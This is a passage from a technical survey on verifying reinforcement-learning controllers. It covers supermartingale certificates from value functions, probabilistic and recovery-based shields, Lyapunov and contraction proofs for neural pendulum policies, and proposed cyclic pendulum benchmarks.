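The value function that reinforcement learning already computes can serve as a certificate. It gives the expected total of discounted future rewards from each state under a given policy. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that it encodes a Streett supermartingale if the reward is chosen suitably.

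For infinitely many visits to a target, the reward is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. Let U be the policy's value function and γ the discount factor. The certificate is

W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(x).

W is never negative, because 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total reward. Outside the target, moving one step closer removes one factor of γ from the value of the next visit, so on average U rises and W falls.

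The theorem requires an invariant set that contains the starting states. From every state in this set, the policy must reach the target with probability 1, in at most H steps on average. Outside the target, W then falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step on average.

If a robot returns to its target exactly every 20 steps and γ is 0.99, the value k steps before a visit is 5.49 · 0.99ᵏ, so W falls by about 0.05 per step and rises again after the visit. If a lap takes 1,000 steps, the smallest decrease is 0.0000004, while W is close to 100. A value function learned by a neural network would have to be extremely accurate to pass the check. Raising γ to 0.999 for the same lap makes the smallest decrease about 0.0006, and W is then below 1,000.

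For other tasks, this reward also has to cover states from which the run will never visit A or B again, and these states are usually hard to compute. Abate, Contro and colleagues therefore offer a second design with a reward in B and a penalty in the rest of A. It discounts only steps from rewarded or penalised states. It requires a limit on the average number of visits to A before the next visit to B, and a reward that is large enough compared with the penalty.

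They tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid with walls, where the robot moves in the intended direction two thirds of the time and sideways otherwise. For each of eight tasks, they compared a policy that succeeds with probability 1 with one that does not. They computed the value functions exactly and checked the certificate's conditions at every reachable state. The certificates passed for all eight policies that succeed with probability 1 and failed for the other eight. Using the model checker PRISM, which calculates the probabilities directly, they found that those other policies had between a 2 and 83 percent chance of success.

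The check would also detect a much rarer failure. If a policy breaks down once in a million laps, the broken state is reachable. From there the system never visits the target again, so W stays constant where it should fall.

PRISM can already compute the answer without a certificate on a model this small, since the largest task has at most 2,800 states with the automaton included. The theorems also cover continuous states, but Abate and colleagues leave tests with neural networks and estimated values to future work. A certificate that passes the check is valid no matter how it was found, but if an estimated value function fails, the cause may be the estimate rather than the policy.

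### Shields with a risk budget

The shields described earlier treat the environment as an opponent and block any action that could lead to a violation. If every action carries some risk, they block every action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead sets a limit p on the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. This limit applies both during and after training.

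The shield first calculates, for each state, an upper bound on the smallest achievable chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. It then adds a risk budget to the state, starting at p. With each action, the policy also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield enforces two rules:

- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the present budget.
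- No state may receive a budget below its calculated risk, which is 1 for an unsafe state.

The budget is therefore a supermartingale that starts at p and equals 1 in every unsafe state, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most p.

On a cyclic task, taking a fixed risk on every lap soon uses up the risk budget. Suppose p is 0.01 and a shortcut causes a crash with probability 0.005. After one safe use of the shortcut, the remaining budget is at most 0.005025, and after a second it is at most 0.000025. The shield then blocks the shortcut on every later lap, so the robot needs another route that is almost free of risk. If every way of completing a lap has at least some fixed risk, and stopping is no safer, the robot will eventually crash with probability 1, so no limit below 1 can be met.

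The method needs a finite model with known probabilities for everything that affects safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on a data-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, with risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05. The models ranged from 81 states to more than 100,000. The policies respected the limits during and after training, and earned more reward than two methods that learn to respect a safety limit without a shield. On the bridge-crossing tasks, training took much longer with the shield because the policy had to learn a detour around lava. Episodes lasted at most 40 to 1,000 steps, so the tests did not show how a policy behaves once its risk budget is nearly gone.

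### Backup policies with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for a known model. A Gaussian process learns the system's motion from data and predicts each next state, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. The shield uses these predictions to run the recovery test from model predictive shielding. It allows the learned action at step t if the chance that the backup policy could not recover afterwards is at most a tolerance ε_t.

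If the tolerances over T steps sum to ε, the system stays safe for those steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For a total risk of 1 percent over 10,000 steps, each step can have a tolerance of one in a million. A guarantee without a time limit requires tolerances that shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to be at most ε.

One such choice is ε_t = ε/((t + 1)(t + 2)). With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps per second, the tolerance after one hour is about 3 · 10⁻¹³. If the prediction is normally distributed, the shield must keep the expected state 7.2 standard deviations from a limit, up from 2.6 at the start. Few learned models are reliable that far into the tails of their predictions.

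The shrinking tolerance can also end the task. A normal distribution gives every outcome some probability, so if the limits are fixed, the predicted risk of crossing them eventually exceeds the tolerance. If the best available plan keeps the system eight standard deviations from the limit, the shield rejects every learned action after about 22 hours. The backup policy then has permanent control, and in Goodall and Belardinelli's design it holds the system near a rest point. A constant tolerance would let the learned policy continue, but it would limit the risk only over a stated number of steps.

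The proof also assumes that engineers already have a linear backup policy and an invariant set in which the policy keeps the system under any disturbance or sensor noise. The disturbances have a known limit, but Goodall and Belardinelli model the sensor noise as normally distributed, so it has no limit. A linear controller responds in proportion to the measured state, so a large enough measurement error could drive the system out of any bounded set. Strictly, the assumption can hold only if the noise is limited too. They report no constraint violations in simulated control tasks.

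## The inverted pendulum as a test case

The inverted pendulum is a standard test for verified neural policies. It has only two state variables, so a set of states can be plotted in the plane. Its equations are short and well known, and its upright equilibrium is unstable. But in most of these tests the policy must bring the rod to rest, while a cyclic task usually requires the rod to keep moving.

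### How a solver checks convergence to upright

The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to it. In the discrete-time version that Long and colleagues use, a Lyapunov function V is again zero at the upright state and positive elsewhere, and it must decrease from each state x to the next state x′, that is, V(x′) < V(x).

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a policy and V together in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. Their most successful design sets V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that always keeps different states a minimum distance apart. This makes V positive everywhere except upright, however G is trained, so the only condition left to check is that V decreases.

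They divide a square of states into cells. In each cell, a solver looks for the largest possible value of V(x′) − V(x). The networks consist of units that output z = max(0, a) for an input a, and the solver can represent each unit exactly with one yes-or-no variable b. If a is known to lie between −2 and 3, for example, the constraints are

a = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ 3b, 0 ≤ s ≤ 2(1 − b).

With b = 1, s is zero and z equals a. With b = 0, z is zero and a is negative or zero. The sine in the pendulum's dynamics does not fit this form, so linear functions bound the next state from above and below. The solver therefore also considers some next states that cannot occur. If the largest change in V that it finds is still negative, V falls everywhere in the cell.

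A run might leave the square even though V decreases throughout it, so the decrease alone does not give a region of attraction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore compute c*, the smallest value of V among the states just outside the square that a run could step to. The states in the square with V < c* form an invariant set, because V decreases along any run that starts there and would have to rise for the run to leave.

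### What the torque limit decides

The difficulty of a pendulum task depends heavily on the torque ratio r, the motor's torque limit divided by the largest torque gravity exerts on the rod. For a point mass at the end of the rod, r = u_max/(mgℓ).

If r is above 1, the motor can hold the rod at any angle and lift it arbitrarily slowly. If r is below 1, the motor cannot hold the rod horizontal, so momentum has to carry the rod through part of the upward swing.

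One push may still be enough. Suppose the rod starts at rest at the bottom, without friction, and has turned through an angle φ. Full torque has then done work u_maxφ, and lifting the rod has taken mgℓ(1 − cos φ). The rod keeps moving as long as

rφ > 1 − cos φ.

The largest value of (1 − cos φ)/φ is about 0.725, at 134 degrees. A motor with a ratio r above 0.725 can therefore swing the rod up in one push, while a weaker one has to swing it back and forth. With r = 0.4, pushing at full torque in the direction of motion takes the rod to 49 degrees on one side, then to 122 degrees on the other, and to the top on the third swing.

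Long and colleagues use a pendulum with m = 0.15 kg and ℓ = 0.5 m, and limit the torque to 6 N·m when they train a policy and certificate together. This limit is 8.2 times the maximum torque needed to cancel gravity. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the same pendulum.

Gymnasium's *Pendulum-v1*, which has no cart, is much harder. Long and colleagues describe its torque limit of 2 N·m as mgℓ/5, which is 0.2 times the largest gravity torque for a point mass. Gymnasium's equations describe a uniform rod, whose weight acts at its middle, so the largest gravity torque is half as big and the ratio is 0.4. With either ratio, the policy has to swing the rod several times to bring it upright.

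Whether the motor must swing the rod depends on both the torque ratio and the region tested. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) limit the torque to 0.7 N·m, which is 0.95 times gravity's maximum torque. They estimate regions of attraction only within 0.73 radians of upright, where gravity exerts at most two thirds of its maximum torque. The motor can hold the rod anywhere in that range, so this test does not require swinging either.

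### What recent experiments established

Ledesma Martin and Pauli verified that V decreases on a square reaching 12 radians and 12 radians per second in each direction. Over five training runs, their best design certified an average area of 132, in units of radians times radians per second, compared with 60 for a simple quadratic V. They then verified further rings around the square without retraining, which raised the average to 821. Training and verification together took 259 seconds on average.

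Long and colleagues relax the Lyapunov condition instead. V may rise for a few steps as long as

(1/M) Σ σᵢV(xᵢ) < V(x),

where x₁, …, x_M are the next M states and the non-negative weights σᵢ average at least 1. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, V could go from 1 to 2 and then to 0.7, because the weighted average is 0.96. At least one of the next M values must be below V(x), since otherwise the average could not be. A run may therefore leave a set of the form V ≤ c, but it returns within M steps, and the solver also checks that it stays inside the larger square in the meantime.

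On the pendulum with the strong motor, the certified area grew from 43 with M = 1 to 77 with M = 2 and 90 with M = 3. Verification took longer with more steps because the solver had to bound more future states.

Contraction is a different property and concerns the distance between neighbouring runs. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trains a policy and a contraction metric for a frictionless pendulum with a torque ratio of 4. He divides a rectangle of states into at least 256 smaller ones. For each, he bounds every entry of the matrix in the contraction inequality and checks that the largest eigenvalue of the resulting worst-case matrix is not positive. The training loss reaches zero only when every small rectangle passes this check, so reaching zero completes the proof.

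The final rectangle covers angles up to 160 degrees and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. Davydov's derivation uses a contraction rate of zero, which guarantees only that neighbouring runs do not move apart. The rectangle is also not invariant, because a rod that is moving outward at the 160-degree edge leaves it immediately. A ball in the learned metric, centred on the upright position and contained in the rectangle, would be invariant, but Davydov does not compute one.

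Long and colleagues took policies trained on *Pendulum-v1* by three standard methods, added a correction network to each policy's value function, and tested the relaxed condition with M = 15. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for every policy, which gives 99 percent confidence that it fails on less than 0.05 percent of the region sampled.

If a policy's action varies continuously with the rod's position and speed, as a standard network's output does, the policy cannot make upright a stable state that attracts every starting state. The starting states at rest, one for each angle, form a closed loop, like a rubber band around a pipe. The system moves and stretches the band, but with *Pendulum-v1*'s short time steps it cannot tear the band or take it off the pipe. If upright were stable and attracted every state, the whole band would eventually shrink to a small patch near upright,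 which is impossible while it still circles the pipe. At least one starting state therefore never settles upright, but such states can be far too rare to appear among 10,000 samples.

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, simulated a trained *Pendulum-v1* policy from many starting states and found that the runs gathered at the upright position. They also give what they call a formal guarantee, which bounds the distance between two runs after T steps by their initial distance times e^(σT), where σ is the highest rate of separation they measured within 1.6 units of upright. With σ = 0.7158 and T = 20 steps, or one second, the factor is about 1.65 million. The bound therefore guarantees that two runs will be within 0.05 of each other after one second only if they start less than about 3 · 10⁻⁸ apart. The bound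 is also not rigorous, because Nasir and Zenati estimated σ from simulations at separate points.

| Experiment | Model | Torque ratio | Region | Time | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, joint training | Friction, 0.05 s steps | 8.2 | Area of 43 to 90 | Longer for larger M | Proof of convergence to upright |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Friction, 0.05 s steps | 8.2 | Average area of 132, or 821 after extension | 259 s, including training | Proof that V falls, except very close to upright |
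| Davydov | No friction, continuous time | 4 | Up to 160° and 5.33 rad/s | Part of training | Proof that neighbouring runs do not separate while inside |
| Long and colleagues, existing policies | *Pendulum-v1* | 0.4 | 10,000 sampled states | 40 minutes to train the certificate | Condition holds at every sample |
| Nasir and Zenati | *Pendulum-v1* | 0.4 | Within 1.6 units of upright | Not reported | Simulated convergence and a 20-step estimate |

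The certified areas are hard to interpret physically because the first two models treat the angle as an unbounded number. Angles 0 and 2π are the same upright position of the rod, but these models count them as different states. In one run, Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified an area of 1,511, and the bounds built into V imply that this region includes a rod at rest at 2π. That rod is already upright, but the policy has to make it fall and turn through a full circle to reach 0.

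### The states that verifiers leave out

Near upright, V(x′) − V(x) approaches zero, and a solver can no longer reliably distinguish a small decrease from a small increase. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore leave a small neighbourhood of upright unchecked. They state that their result does not establish asymptotic stability, the property that runs starting near upright stay near it and converge to it.

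Such a proof can establish recurrence. V falls by at least some fixed amount in each of the finitely many checked cells, so it is a ranking function whose target is the unchecked neighbourhood. Every run from the certified region therefore reaches this neighbourhood within a fixed number of steps. If one step from the neighbourhood never leads outside the certified region, the rod also keeps returning to the neighbourhood forever, though it may move around inside without settling.

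A larger gap can allow a false certificate to pass the check. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, compared training methods on 150 pendulum cases with torque ratios from 1.1 to 5.1. Two earlier methods left out a disc of radius 0.2 around upright, and some of their certificates passed the check although V increased near upright. In one example they show, training had exploited the gap and produced a function that was not a Lyapunov function.

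Their own method leaves no gap and succeeded in 90 percent of cases, compared with 12 and 55 percent for the two earlier methods. An extra term in the training loss raised the rate to 99 percent. However, their check tests only the points on a grid with a spacing of 0.002, about 16 million states. Extending the result to the states between those points would require the decrease to exceed a fixed margin, which is impossible near upright because the decrease shrinks to zero there.

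### Perfect reward without stability

A policy can balance a pole without being stable, as Bastani and colleagues found in their decision-tree experiments. They trained a neural network to balance a cart-pole and extracted a decision tree from it. Both earned the perfect reward of 200, but neither was stable. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height, so bringing it to rest did not increase the reward.

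Bastani and colleagues do not describe the motion that remained. Their earlier cart-pole policy could only choose a push of −1 or 1. If this policy had the same restriction, it could not have been stable, because its next push would move a cart-pole that was upright and at rest.

The pendulum with the weak 0.3 N·m motor shows what happens instead. Suppose the policy chooses full torque in one direction or the other every 0.02 seconds, always against the sign of ξ = θ + θ̇/ω₀. For positive ξ, the next value is

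ξ′ = 1.093ξ − 0.038,

and for negative ξ the sign of the last term changes. If |ξ| starts below 0.408, it shrinks until it is at most 0.038, and it then stays there forever. The rod eventually leans by no more than about 2.2 degrees, far inside the 12-degree limit of the cart-pole benchmark.

But ξ never settles at zero, because from there it jumps to 0.038 or −0.038. It can alternate between 0.018 and −0.018, which keeps the rod in a small cycle. This cycle is unstable, because any error in ξ grows by 9 percent per step until the policy pushes twice in the same direction. In this example, the rod remains in an invariant set and keeps returning to a neighbourhood of upright, but it does not converge to rest or to a periodic motion.

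A verifier that skips values of |ξ| below 0.02 would miss the violation, because |ξ| falls at every step while it is between 0.018 and 0.408. The policy is still good for a task that only requires the rod to stay up.

To obtain a stable policy, Bastani and colleagues trained another tree, which can choose any force within its limits, to imitate a conventional controller. Near upright, the tree's action is a linear function of the state, so sum-of-squares programming can check the Lyapunov conditions all the way to the equilibrium. The search took 3.9 seconds, whereas a method that checked small cells one by one had covered only 10⁻¹⁵ of the same region's volume after more than ten minutes.

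The certified region contains all states in which each of the four variables is at most 0.03, so it is only guaranteed to cover leans of up to 1.7 degrees. The proof also replaces the cart-pole's equations with a polynomial approximation.

### What balancing shows about cycling

The task in *Pendulum-v1* is to swing a rod upright and keep it there. Raising the rod involves repeated swings, but they stop once it is upright. A proof that the pendulum comes to rest therefore gives no evidence that a policy can keep a machine moving.

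Some of the methods may still transfer to cyclic tasks. A solver that bounds the one-step change in V can check a ranking function in the same way, with a target set replacing the upright position. The relaxed condition of Long and colleagues allows V to rise for part of a cycle, which walking robots often need. Contraction in every direction works for a repeating motion only if the policy has a clock.

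Besides the pendulum, Long and colleagues and Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify policies for a vehicle that follows a circle of radius 10 metres at 2 m/s, which is the closest these papers come to a cyclic task. The state consists of the distance from the circle and the error in heading. When both are zero, the system is at equilibrium and the vehicle laps the circle about every 31 seconds. Converging to this equilibrium therefore means converging to a periodic motion, as it does with the transverse coordinates used for gaits.

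Both groups certified regions of attraction for the vehicle, although Ledesma Martin and Pauli again left out a small neighbourhood of zero error. The largest average area in their study, 56, came from the quadratic V rather than a neural one. But the model fixes the vehicle's speed, so the proof concerns only steering and assumes that the vehicle keeps moving around the circle.

The pendulum is worth keeping as a common baseline because researchers can compare methods on identical equations and check a claimed region by simulation. For the weak motor, they can also work out by hand which states are recoverable. A method that fails on a pendulum is unlikely to work on a walking robot, and the small state space makes failures easy to see, as in the plots that exposed the false certificates.

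Success on the pendulum is much weaker evidence that a verification method will work on harder systems. Dividing each state variable into 16 intervals gives 256 cells for a pendulum, which has two state variables, but about 280 trillion for a robot with twelve. Long and colleagues certified a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, but they had not yet applied their method to systems as large as humanoid robots. The pendulum also has no impacts, and a motor eight times stronger than gravity removes the main physical difficulty of balancing.

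### Pendulums that have to keep moving

A few changes would make the pendulum a direct test of cycling. The mass and length would stay at m = 0.15 kg and ℓ = 0.5 m, with the 0.3 N·m motor, whose torque is 0.41 times mgℓ. The friction coefficient should drop from 0.1 to 0.02, because at 0.1 this motor could not keep the rod rotating. The model should also treat angles that differ by a full turn as the same position.

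In a rotating version, the rod starts at the top with a speed of at least 2 radians per second and has to satisfy

G (0 < θ̇ ≤ 12) ∧ G F≤1.5 top,

with time in seconds. A rod at rest fails immediately. If the motor stays off, friction slows the rod until it no longer reaches the top. Constant full torque fails too, because friction balances it only at an average speed of about 15 radians per second, which is above the limit.

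Near the lower end of the permitted speeds, overcoming friction takes an average torque of about 0.12 N·m, which leaves the motor some torque for corrections. A constant torque of 0.15 N·m would keep an undisturbed rod rotating if it started at 2 radians per second, so the benchmark should also include random pushes. These pushes need a fixed maximum size for the proof to cover all time.

This version would keep the pendulum's main advantage as a benchmark. At the top, the angle is known and only the speed can vary, so the return map gives the speed on each pass as a function of the speed on the previous one. Researchers could plot the true map with the verifier's bounds around it and see how much overestimation in those bounds contributes to a failed proof.

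A swinging version would test repeated visits to two separate sets. The rod has to reach the horizontal position on the left and on the right infinitely often, but must never go over the top:

G F left ∧ G F right ∧ G ¬top.

The motor is too weak to hold the rod horizontal, so the policy cannot satisfy either of the visiting requirements by holding it there. The energy E defined earlier must be above 0 for the rod to pass the horizontal and below 19.62 for it to stay below the top. A policy that keeps E between 2 and 15 leaves a margin at both limits. Without friction, a full swing back and forth in that range takes between 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, so the specification could also set a deadline for visiting each side.

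If the rod starts at rest at the bottom, the policy has to build up the swing and then stop adding energy in time. A policy trained only to reach the two sides once might keep pushing and send the rod over the top, and a short test might end before that happens. Adding a stop that the rod strikes on every swing would introduce sudden changes in velocity, like those in the rimless wheel and walking robots.
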